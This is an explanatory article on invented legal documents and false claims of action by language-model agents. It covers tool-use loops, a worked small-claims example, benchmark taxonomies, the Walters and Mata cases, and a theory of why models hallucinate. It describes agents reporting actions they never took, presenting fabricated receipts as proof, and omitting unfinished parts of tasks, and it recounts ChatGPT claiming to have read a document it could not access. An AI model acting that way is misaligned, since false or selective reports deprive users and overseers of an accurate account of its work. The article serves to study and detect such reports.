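# Invented legal documents and false claims of action by language-model agents, and how to check them

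## What an agent's claim of action is, and the ways it can be false

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop with software tools. The tools let it act outside the conversation, for example by sending an email, transferring money or filing a document with a court. When it finishes, the agent normally writes a short report of what it did, and a user who did not watch the work has only that report to rely on. Sometimes the report is false, and the agent says it sent an email that was never sent or filed a document that the court never received. Language models, with or without tools, also invent legal complaints, court rulings and receipts.

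Invented legal documents and false claims of action both count as hallucination, meaning fluent model output that states something false or unsupported as fact. The word implies nothing about intent. In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) note that earlier research applied the term to unfaithful or nonsensical text, and argue that for agents it has to cover mistaken actions as well. A false report of an action doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is text but its truth depends on what the agent did.

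### How a model writes and how an agent acts

A language model takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a marker that ends its turn. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working agent system, describes this as "fluent completion over its context", where the context is all the text the model receives as input. The model produces a sentence about a lawsuit the same way it produces one about the weather, and no step in the computation involves checking with a court.

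Getting from text to action takes a second piece of software. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, sets out the cycle:

1. The developer's application sends the model the user's instruction and a list of tools, with the name of each tool and the arguments it accepts.
2. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and filling in its arguments.
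3. The application reads the request and runs the operation.
4. The application adds the tool result (whatever the operation returned) to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats for as long as the model keeps writing tool calls. When it writes ordinary text instead, that text is the final message.

Cohere's *Tool use overview* describes the same division of labour for Cohere's models. Some tools run on the model developer's servers instead of in the customer's application, but software other than the model still runs them. An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results.

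Anthropic writes of actions such as sending an email or updating a record, "The model can describe these actions, but only a tool can perform ..." The model generates the sentence "I have filed the complaint", while other software does the filing if a tool call requests it. A tool result showing success makes the model more likely to report success, so the claim and the action can match, but nothing in the model forces them to. The agent's loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the task is complete, and no step in the basic loop checks the final message against what actually happened.

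*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a benchmark, or set of test tasks, on office software, illustrates the gap between claiming an action and performing it. At each turn, the model writes either a command for the software to run or a declaration that the task is done, with a brief summary. The instructions tell the model to declare completion only when the task is fully complete, but they are only text in its context, and the model can still make a false declaration. To check whether the task was complete, Pysklo and colleagues ignore the declaration and compare the service's database before and after the run.

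They also formalize this point by treating a service as a function *f*: (*r*, *S*) → (*S′*, *O*), which takes a request *r* and the service's current state *S* and produces a new state *S′* and an output *O*. The agent observes only *r* and *O*. "I have filed the complaint" is a claim about *S′*, which the agent has to infer from *O*, or from the rest of its context if there is no *O*. Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish the true state of the environment from the agent's "belief state", its internal picture of the environment. In their example, a command to turn off the lights works with 90% probability and otherwise leaves them on, because of network delay or a system error. An agent that sends the command and reports the lights off without checking will be wrong about 10% of the time, and its false reports will be worded the same as its true ones.

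### One small-claims complaint, five false reports

In this invented example, Maria Ortega asks an agent to file a small-claims complaint against Harbor Property Management, which has kept her $1,800 deposit. San Bernardino Superior Court's *Small Claims eFiling FAQ* describes the real procedure. Electronic filers must send their documents through an approved provider, which passes them to a central filing system. The system delivers them to the court, where a clerk accepts or rejects them. The provider emails a confirmation with the date, the time and a transaction ID. The filer learns from a separate notice whether the court accepted the filing.

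The agent's final message is a claimed action, which is a statement that it has done something in an external system. The external system is the court, bank, mail server or database where the action should take effect. The system of record is the external system whose entry is authoritative. For a lawsuit, that is the court's docket, the official list of filings and events in a case; for a payment, it would be the bank's ledger. A postcondition is a statement about the external system that must be true if the action took effect. For Ortega's lawsuit, the postcondition might be that the court has exactly one new case with Ortega as plaintiff and Harbor as defendant, and that the claim in it is for $1,800. A read-back is a separate, read-only query that checks whether the postcondition holds.

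Every version of the story below ends with the same message: "I have filed your small-claims complaint against Harbor Property Management for $1,800." A checker can't tell from the wording which version occurred, but can tell from the trace and the docket.

| What happened | What the trace contains | What the docket contains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent filed the complaint correctly | A submission call, a success result, later an acceptance notice | One case that matches the instruction |
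| The agent made no tool call | Perhaps a saved draft, then the final message | No case |
| The call failed | A submission call followed by an error | No case |
| The provider took the request and the court never processed it | A submission call and a success result with a transaction ID | No case |
| The agent filed the wrong thing | A submission call with a wrong name or amount, and a success result | A case that does not match the instruction |
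| A person filed the complaint | No successful submission call | One case that matches the instruction |

**No tool call.** A phantom action is a claimed action for which the agent never made any tool call. The trace shows whether a call was made, but it can mislead a checker in two ways. First, some agents, such as those in *Agent-Diff*, act by writing and running code, so a submission can be inside a script. The absence of a call named "submit" therefore proves little until someone has read the scripts. Second, a trace can contain tool results that no tool produced. In some agent designs, the software must stop the model where a tool result belongs, and *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, lists among its problem types a model that runs past that point and writes the result itself. The checker therefore needs a trace that the surrounding software recorded, with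 each entry attributed to the program that produced it, rather than a log that the agent retypes in its final message.

**The call failed.** The agent tried to act, but perhaps the provider rejected its login, or the agent requested a tool that does not exist and the software refused the call. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent behaviour that goes wrong without any attacker, uses the category "state false report" for cases where a tool returns failure, partial completion or an unknown outcome and the agent reports success. Its annotation rules label the action and the later report separately. That seems right, because a failed submission followed by "the provider rejected the login, so nothing has gone to the court" is an ordinary fault with an accurate report. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls that outcome honest failure.

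An unknown outcome needs more care than a plain error. If the connection drops after the agent sends the filing request but before the provider answers, the trace ends in a timeout, and the case may or may not later appear on the docket. The agent then lacks evidence for both "I have filed" and "the filing failed", even if one happens to be true. A user who is told that the filing failed may file twice.

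**The provider accepted the filing, but the court never processed it.** The trace shows a success result and a transaction ID, so an honest reader could think the job was done. According to the help pages of Odyssey File & Serve, an electronic filing system, a submitted document goes into a clerk's review queue, and review typically takes one or two business days. The system only delivers filings, and the court decides on them. Filings can also get stuck before they reach the queue. A pending charge on the card statement doesn't prove acceptance, because it may appear at once, while the system collects the fee only if the court accepts the filing. In the status list of the Delaware JP Court (2020), the state's Justice of the Peace Court, a document at this stage is "Awaiting Approval", and only one that the court has reviewed and accepted is "Filed".

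An empty docket is normal an hour after submission. After two weeks, it suggests that the document was rejected or lost. Under the small-claims rules of the Rhode Island District Court (2014), a rejected filing never enters the docket. An agent's claim to have filed a document can also become true later. If the clerk accepts a document that arrived before midnight on a court day, San Bernardino marks it as filed that day, and Rhode Island gives a promptly corrected filing the date of the original attempt. But when the agent made the claim, the accurate report would have been "submitted, awaiting review".

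A variant that is harder to detect is the one *AgentRobustBench* calls the silent no-op, in which a tool returns success but changes nothing. The trace matches that of a correct filing up to the acceptance notice, so only a check of the external system can reveal the failure.

**The agent does the wrong thing.** It names the wrong defendant (Harbor Property *Maintenance*), claims the wrong sum ($8,100), or files the same complaint twice. A checker who only looks for a case will find one and pass it. The clerk catches some of these errors, and San Bernardino lists duplicate filings and mismatched party information among its common reasons for rejection. But a clerk can't know what sum Ortega meant to claim, and acceptance, as Odyssey File & Serve defines it, means only that the court has taken the document into the case. The remedy is a postcondition detailed enough to rule these errors out.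 In *Agent-Diff*, each expected change specifies the type of change, the kind of record, the required field values and the number of matching records. Any other change to the database fails the task, except changes to fields the test explicitly ignores, such as timestamps. Under a rule like that, a second copy of the complaint counts as an error even if the first is correct.

A claim can also mislead by omission. If Ortega asked for a fee waiver too, but the agent filed only the complaint, then "I have filed your complaint" is true but misleading as a report on the task. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using agents, calls this selective reporting and notes that finding it requires comparing the report with the original request.

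An agent may claim to have filed a case that a person actually filed. If Ortega's brother takes the paper form to the clerk's window, the docket will contain exactly the case the agent described, but the agent's claim will still be false. A checker therefore has to ask separately whether the event happened, who or what caused it, and whether the agent's account is accurate. The docket entry by itself shows only that the event happened. To establish that the agent caused it, the checker needs something that ties the trace to the case, such as a transaction ID that appears in both the tool result and the provider's acceptance notice. Pysklo and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each test run a private copy of the service, so that every change in the database must come from the agent, but other people can change a real court's docket.

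### When the agent supplies a document as proof

An invented document is a text in the form of a complaint, ruling, filing or receipt that corresponds to no real document. A chatbot with no tools can describe a lawsuit that nobody brought, complete with a case number, without claiming to have done anything. An agent can also falsely claim "I have emailed the clerk" without inventing a document. A reader can check a document by looking for an original in the system of record, and a claim of action by looking for the act and its effect. The complaint that the agent drafts for Ortega is a real draft, though unfiled, and becomes an invented document only when the agent presents it as the filed copy.

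When Ortega asks for proof, the agent can support a false claim of action with an invented document, such as a confirmation email, a transaction ID or a first page with the clerk's stamp. A model can write any of these as text. *AgentDecept* describes such cases in general terms as fabricated completion evidence. A receipt is a record of an action, issued or signed by a party other than the agent, so a checker needs to know where the document came from. The provider's email, read in Ortega's own inbox, is a receipt, but only for the submission. The same words in the agent's final message are another claim by the agent, so they can't confirm that it acted.

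### How other researchers name these errors

The vocabulary in this field has not settled, and the same word can refer to quite different faults. Advani uses "false success" to mean an agent's report that a task is complete when the state of the external system shows that it is not. A phantom action is usually one kind of false success, because nothing changes if no tool runs. The brother at the clerk's window is an exception, because the claimed action is a phantom but the state of the court happens to match the claim.

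The survey by Lin and colleagues sorts agent hallucinations into five types by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication. Its definition of execution hallucination, in which agents claim to have completed steps they never performed, seems to describe phantom actions. But both of its subtypes are defective tool calls. In one, the agent chooses a tool that is irrelevant or does not exist, and in the other, it fills in a tool's parameters wrongly. The survey's examples are a call to an invented travel-information tool and a call to a real one with an extra language setting. Neither error becomes a false claim until the agent misreports the outcome. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "tool hallucination" only for defective calls, and in the setting it describes, software can catch most of them by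 comparing the call with a list of permitted tools. That check would not catch a phantom action, which involves no call.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for identifying which step in a trace first led the agent to a wrong answer. One of its 14 subcategories, "missing tool", covers a required call that the agent did not make, but none covers then claiming to have made it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) fills part of this gap with "perception hallucination", which it defines as calling the right tool and then misreading, omitting or distorting the result. Lin and colleagues use the same phrase for faulty sensors and poor encoding of images or sound.

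The closest matches come from work that starts with agents' reports. Pysklo and colleagues distinguish action hallucination (claiming an action that does not appear in the trace), outcome hallucination (claiming success despite evidence against it) and state hallucination (describing something that does not exist, such as a created file). Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, built their categories from users' complaints on Reddit. They call reports of actions the agent never took "execution misrepresentation", and separate these from misstatements about the environment, the agent's tools and its sources. *AgentDecept* uses the word deception for overlapping behaviour. Deception is a stronger term than hallucination, and checking a docket cannot show which term applies, because an empty docket looks the same whatever produced the false claim.

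## Lawsuits, complaints and rulings that models invented

Court cases provide the best records of invented legal documents, because judges and opposing lawyers can make people hand over their chat logs and explain under oath how they used the output. Two disputes from 2023 have especially full records. *Walters v. OpenAI* arose after ChatGPT invented a lawsuit against a real person, and in *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed court rulings that ChatGPT had invented. The models involved are long out of date, but in 2026 people were still filing invented rulings and judges were still working out how to respond.

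### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, sued Bob Ferguson, then the attorney general of Washington state, over his office's investigations of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com and sat on the foundation's board, received a press release with a link to the complaint. He decided to have ChatGPT summarize it. The most detailed account of what followed is OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which cites the chat logs and Riehl's sworn testimony. OpenAI wrote it to win the case, but the passages of the court's decision that AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, quotes agree with it on the main steps:

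1. Riehl pasted sections of the complaint into the chat and asked for a summary of the allegations. ChatGPT produced an accurate one.
2. He started a new conversation, gave the web address of the complaint and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read or retrieve documents.
3. He entered the address again, with no other text. This time ChatGPT apologized, wrote that it had reviewed the document, and summarized a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of the foundation.
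4. He asked whether it could read the document and gave the address once more. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.
5. He asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT supplied one.

Walters is a radio host and a friend of Riehl's. He had never been the foundation's treasurer or chief financial officer, he was not involved in the Washington lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

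The accurate summary and the invented one came from the same product on the same day. In the first conversation, the text of the complaint was in the model's context. In the second, the model had only a web address containing the foundation's domain name, a date and the word "Complaint". Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version with no internet connection and limited information about anything after 2021. The model had no tool that could open a link, so its statement that it had reviewed the document was a phantom action as well as the introduction to an invented document.

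Riehl searched online for embezzlement accusations against Walters and found none. He looked up the case number ChatGPT had given him, which belonged to an unrelated case. Then he called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who told him that the story was made up. When Riehl challenged ChatGPT, it wrote that the document "appears to be a genuine legal complaint". He published nothing about the supposed lawsuit. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts word for word, and neither got the accusation again. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so this doesn't cast doubt on the original output, but without the saved log nobody could have shown what ChatGPT wrote.

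Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia on 5 June 2023. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) let the case go forward without giving reasons. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a decision made without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that each of her three reasons was enough on its own to support the ruling.

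**The output was not defamatory.** Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that a plaintiff in Georgia must show that people could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts about him. Cason asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it couldn't open the link, the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data, and OpenAI's disclaimers had told him to expect errors. He had also seen ChatGPT make things up before. Cason added that Riehl did not believe the output.

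**OpenAI was not at fault.** Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product that OpenAI knew would hallucinate. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Cason replied that this would be strict liability, making a developer liable for every error however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. She found no malice, partly because Walters did not rebut an OpenAI expert's account of the company's efforts to reduce hallucination.

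**Walters could not recover damages.** He conceded in his deposition that the output had not harmed him. He had also never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can collect punitive damages.

Walters objected to the second ground in particular. California Insider's *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation* quotes an interview in which he complained that OpenAI had "played the public figure card" against him. Eric Goldman's blog has little sympathy for the lawsuit but raises two concerns about the reasoning. If disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, similar claims may be pointless. And if courts measure care against industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the standard it is judged by.

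The first ground also depends heavily on Riehl. He had the real complaint, knew Walters personally and sat on the board of the organization that was supposedly suing Walters. Even so, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its brief that he testified he had at one point suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. A stranger would have had far less reason to doubt the story. Before the ruling, Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* described a much broader argument from OpenAI, that a model's output is probabilistic and so can never really count as a statement of fact. Cason didn't need to accept that argument to rule for the company. Her decision therefore seems to offer little guidance on a private person or a small firm that loses business because readers believe an invented lawsuit is real.

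Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google places above search results. The company alleges that the summary described it as a defendant in a case brought by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. It says that no such case against it existed and that customers cancelled contracts. To succeed where Walters failed, the company would have to prove its losses and show that the summary caused them.

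Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025. He alleged that its chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and had invented an arrest and a criminal charge. The two sides settled that August, so no court decided whether the output was defamatory or whether Meta was at fault.

### Mata v. Avianca

Unlike Riehl, who could compare the invented complaint with the real one, the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had no originals to check against, because the rulings they wanted did not exist. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time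 limit for suing.

The judge, P. Kevin Castel, later held a hearing and set out his findings in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Steven Schwartz did the research. He practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He tried ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and it produced a general argument with no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for more cases. Each request was worded as if such cases existed, and ChatGPT supplied descriptions of them.

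Schwartz had only summaries and excerpts of the rulings when he wrote the brief. He admitted at the hearing that he had looked for the full text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He said he had assumed that ChatGPT was getting the case from somewhere and that it might be unpublished or hard to access. His colleague Peter LoDuca, the lawyer of record, read the brief for style, checked none of the cases it cited, and signed and filed it on 1 March 2023.

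Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the cases. The court searched and could not find several of them either. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of the rulings. Schwartz prepared an affidavit with invented opinions attached, LoDuca signed it, and they filed it on 25 April. The opinions were incomplete, and LoDuca stated in the affidavit that they might contain only what an unnamed "online database" made available.

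The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued the *Varghese* opinion confirmed that it was not authentic. Its docket number and its citation to a printed volume of court decisions were in the right format but belonged to two other cases. The case number that Riehl looked up had the same problem. The opinion named a panel of three real judges, but one of them belonged to a different appeals court. The text began with Susan Varghese suing over a death, then switched to Anish Varghese, whom the airline had refused to let board a flight. It cited other rulings that do not exist, and it broke off without a conclusion.

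Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law. Schwartz gave two accounts of this exchange. In May, he presented the replies as assurances about the cases, which strongly suggested that he had received them before filing. In June, he said that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions on 4 May, that he already suspected the case was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. If the June account is right, the assurance didn't mislead him into filing anything. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith.

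On 22 June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. Much of Castel's reasoning concerned what the lawyers did after Avianca questioned whether the cases existed. He wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April. He also found that they had not broken a federal law against forging a judge's signature or a court's seal, because the invented opinions contained neither.

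### Later sanctions

Judges since then have also considered how lawyers respond when invented material is discovered. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each in June 2026 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes both decisions in a guide for law firms.

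The most severe case in that guide is *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a dispute among siblings over an Oregon winery. The filings contained 15 invented citations and eight misquotations, compared with a handful of invented rulings in *Mata*. After the problem came to light, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support, which the court called a coverup. According to the Los Angeles Times article *How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should...*, the judge permanently dismissed the $29 million lawsuit. Vaquill puts the total financial penalty at $110,204.38.

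Most penalties are far smaller. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk had caught invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were absent from the cited rulings or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion, since a brief with invented quotations can still be right on the law.

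### Counting the cases

The usual source for the scale of the problem is a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started in April 2025. Under the rules in his *AI Hallucination Cases*, it includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An allegation by the other side is not enough, although he makes some exceptions that he describes as judgment calls. The database had 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

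She also reports that the number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth, which was then a little over half finished. He mainly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

The decline may not be real, because decisions often reach the database late. On 29 December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712. But subtracting the 2026 quarters from Robert's total leaves about 944 decisions from 2025 and earlier. Charlotin therefore seems to have added more than 200 older decisions after the end of the year, which raised the count for that period by about a third. A similar increase would lift the third quarter of 2026 to around 500, above the current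 figure for the first quarter. The figures suggest that the rapid growth of 2025 has ended, but it is too early to say that the number of cases is falling.

The other breakdowns come from different dates, so they don't add up to a single total:

| Breakdown | Figures | Size of the database at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States 1,116; Canada 173; Australia 74; Britain 59 | 1,600 |
| Who filed, US only | People representing themselves 885; lawyers 587; about 20 others | 2,184 |
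| Kind of error | Invented case law about 1,500; misrepresented case law about 750; false quotations about 500 | About 1,800 |

The country figures are from The Straits Times, and Vaquill counted the American filers from a copy of the database that it downloaded on 12 October 2026. The figures for kinds of error are rough and come from Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026). They exceed the number of decisions because one filing can contain several kinds of error. The Blaze News headline is wrong, because there were only about 1,800 decisions at that point and most of them involved people without lawyers. Hicks (2026) notes the same of the database as a whole in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The number of entries involving lawyers is still growing quickly. Vaquill found 14 such American entries for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for roughly the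 first nine months of 2026.

The errors in Charlotin's entries vary widely. In a Utah case, *Garner v. Kadince*, an unlicensed law clerk got an invented ruling from ChatGPT. In Israel, a judge found that a quotation attributed to one of her own earlier judgments was not in it, and that the judgment did not even deal with the question. In a copyright case against Anthropic, an expert cited a real article with an invented title and attribution. Someone who checked only whether the source existed would have missed the second error and might have missed the third.

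### What the count leaves out

A database like this can only include inventions that somebody noticed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI...* (2026) gives three reasons to expect an undercount: many inventions go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely appear where researchers look. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who runs the blog, told the Los Angeles Times that thousands may be escaping notice. He acknowledged that this was a guess, and nobody seems to have a good way to check it.

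The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and he told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there. American lawyers and litigants may well file more invented authorities than anyone else, but the database can't establish that. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate British list, reached 100 cases in October 2026. It includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, so the difference between its total and Charlotin's 59 doesn't measure how many he missed.

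The count can't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If the number of decisions falls, models may be inventing less, lawyers may be checking more, or judges may no longer find the error surprising enough to write about. The count also includes lawyers who weren't punished. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a dollar figure in 158, with a median of $3,000. Many of the others record only a warning.

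It is also often unclear whether a model was responsible. For 466 of those 587 entries, the database lists the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified". In some cases the lawyer admits to using a chatbot, and in others the judge infers it from the type of error.

The database also leaves out cases like Walters's, because it records court decisions about parties who relied on hallucinated material, and Riehl never used the false accusation in court. If a chatbot falsely tells a landlord that a prospective tenant has a fraud conviction, and the landlord quietly rejects the application, there will probably be no record of it.

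### How an invented ruling gets into a court order

In most of these cases, one side's papers cite an invented authority and a judge or an opponent catches it. *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a California dispute over a dog named Kyra, shows what can happen when nobody does. According to the Los Angeles Times, Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz, a San Diego couple, had dissolved their domestic partnership. The order did not mention Kyra, a Labrador who lived with Munoz, and in 2024 Torres Campos asked for shared custody and visits.

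Munoz's lawyer opposed the request and cited two rulings. One, *Marriage of Twigg*, did not exist, and its citation led to a criminal case unrelated to pets or custody. The other, *Marriage of Teegarden*, was a real case, but it was cited with the wrong year and was irrelevant to the dispute. Torres Campos's lawyer did not object to either. When the family court ruled against his client, he drafted the order, as lawyers in American courts commonly do, and the judge signed it with both citations included.

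Three people whose jobs involved checking the law had now let *Twigg* through, and each could assume that someone else had checked it. The signature also put *Twigg*, which had previously appeared only in two parties' arguments, into a genuine court order. Anyone who later found that order in the official file would have had good reason to believe that *Twigg* was real.

Torres Campos's lawyer identified the problem only on appeal, when he told the court that the precedents were "invented case law". Munoz's lawyer insisted that *Twigg* was valid and supplied three more citations for it, which were also fake. She accused Torres Campos's lawyer of incompetence for failing to find the case.

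The original reference came from a blogger's Reddit article about pet custody, which a friend had sent to Munoz and Munoz had passed to her lawyer. The newspaper describes the citations as AI fabrications but doesn't establish how *Twigg* got into the Reddit article. The three additional citations were not in that article. Munoz's lawyer never explained where she got them, although she conceded that fictitious citations "may have" come from her use of AI tools.

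The appeals court fined her $5,000, largely because she had at first denied that the citations were fake and had tried to blame her opponent. It also wrote that both the parties and the court must verify the citations in every order. The court declined to award Torres Campos the case as a penalty for her conduct, because his own lawyers had not checked the citations either. It upheld the decision against him, and Munoz kept the dog.

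## Why a language model writes records of events that never happened

A language model does the same computation when it invents a lawsuit as when it describes a real one, so the explanation has to lie in what training rewards and what the input contains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, gives the most general account and covers two stages of training. In pretraining, developers fit a model to an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model that can continue almost any document. In post-training, they adjust the base model to answer questions and follow instructions, and also try to stop it stating falsehoods with confidence.

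### Why true training text still leads to false output

Real training text contains plenty of mistakes, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will generate errors even if trained on error-free text, because generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them.

They divide all plausible statements into valid ones and errors. They then define a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test as it stands, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. If there are *e* possible errors, a statement counts as "judged valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/*e*. The result is a lower bound on the model's error rate:

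*err* ≥ 2*m* − *v*/*e* − δ

Here *err* is the probability that the base model generates an error, *m* is the share of test statements it misjudges, and *v* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The factor of 2 appears because errors make up only half of the test. The model gives a probability above 1/*e* to each error it classifies as valid, but each error makes up only 1/(2*e*) of the test. The model therefore generates these errors more than twice as often as they occur in the test.

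Now suppose the model judges some valid statements to be errors, and that these make up a share *q* of the training distribution. If the model is calibrated, it also gives the statements below the threshold a total probability of about *q*. At most *v*/*e* of that can fall on valid statements, since there are at most *v* of them and each has a probability of 1/*e* or less. The rest must fall on errors. The misjudged valid statements make up *q*/2 of the test, which gives the factor of 2 again.

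The two subtracted terms are often small. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a person's birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Kalai and colleagues expect the other, δ, to be small after pretraining, because otherwise the developers could improve the model's fit to the text just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

To get a number out of the bound, they consider arbitrary facts, which nothing else in the data helps to predict. A singleton is a question that the training data answers exactly once, and the singleton rate *s* is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation would be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in a collection are the only ones about that person,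 then roughly 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people the collection never mentions. The model has nothing to go on for those people. With at least 99% probability,

*err* ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. Suppose the training data contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are singletons. Then *s* is 0.20, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. With perfect calibration, the base model gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With only one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to about 0.118 and the guaranteed error rate falls below 8%. The simple version of the result, that a base model hallucinates at least as often as the singleton rate, therefore holds only approximately and for large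 collections.

The formula applies only if the training text has no errors, each fact has only one possible wording, the questions come from the same distribution as the training data, and the model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates where the first two conditions fail. Post-training can also undo calibration. They reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. The formula therefore can't predict the error rate of a finished chatbot.

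Kalai and colleagues use birthdays and dissertation titles as examples, and extending their argument to lawsuits is an inference. It seems reasonable for details such as the serial number in a case number, which is nearly arbitrary and has thousands of wrong alternatives. Most lawsuits leave little public text behind, so many would appear only once in the training data and many more would be missing from it. The argument works less well for whether an appeals court upheld a decision. If there is only one wrong answer, the bound's second term equals 2 and the bound falls below zero, so Kalai and colleagues use a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions. The argument also assumes that questions come from the training distribution, but a lawyer's request for a ruling to support an unusual argument doesn't. For lawsuits, the argument therefore supports only a qualitative expectation that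 models will make many errors about obscure cases and few about famous ones, just as they seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

Theories of this kind account for truth only in a limited way. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala counts a statement as a fact if the document distribution contains it. The framework would therefore count a false accusation in those documents as a fact and a real lawsuit missing from them as a hallucination. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but does so by assuming that the training text contains no errors.

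### How grading rewards a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it has no basis for an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing instead. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better even when *p* is tiny. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for "I don't know".

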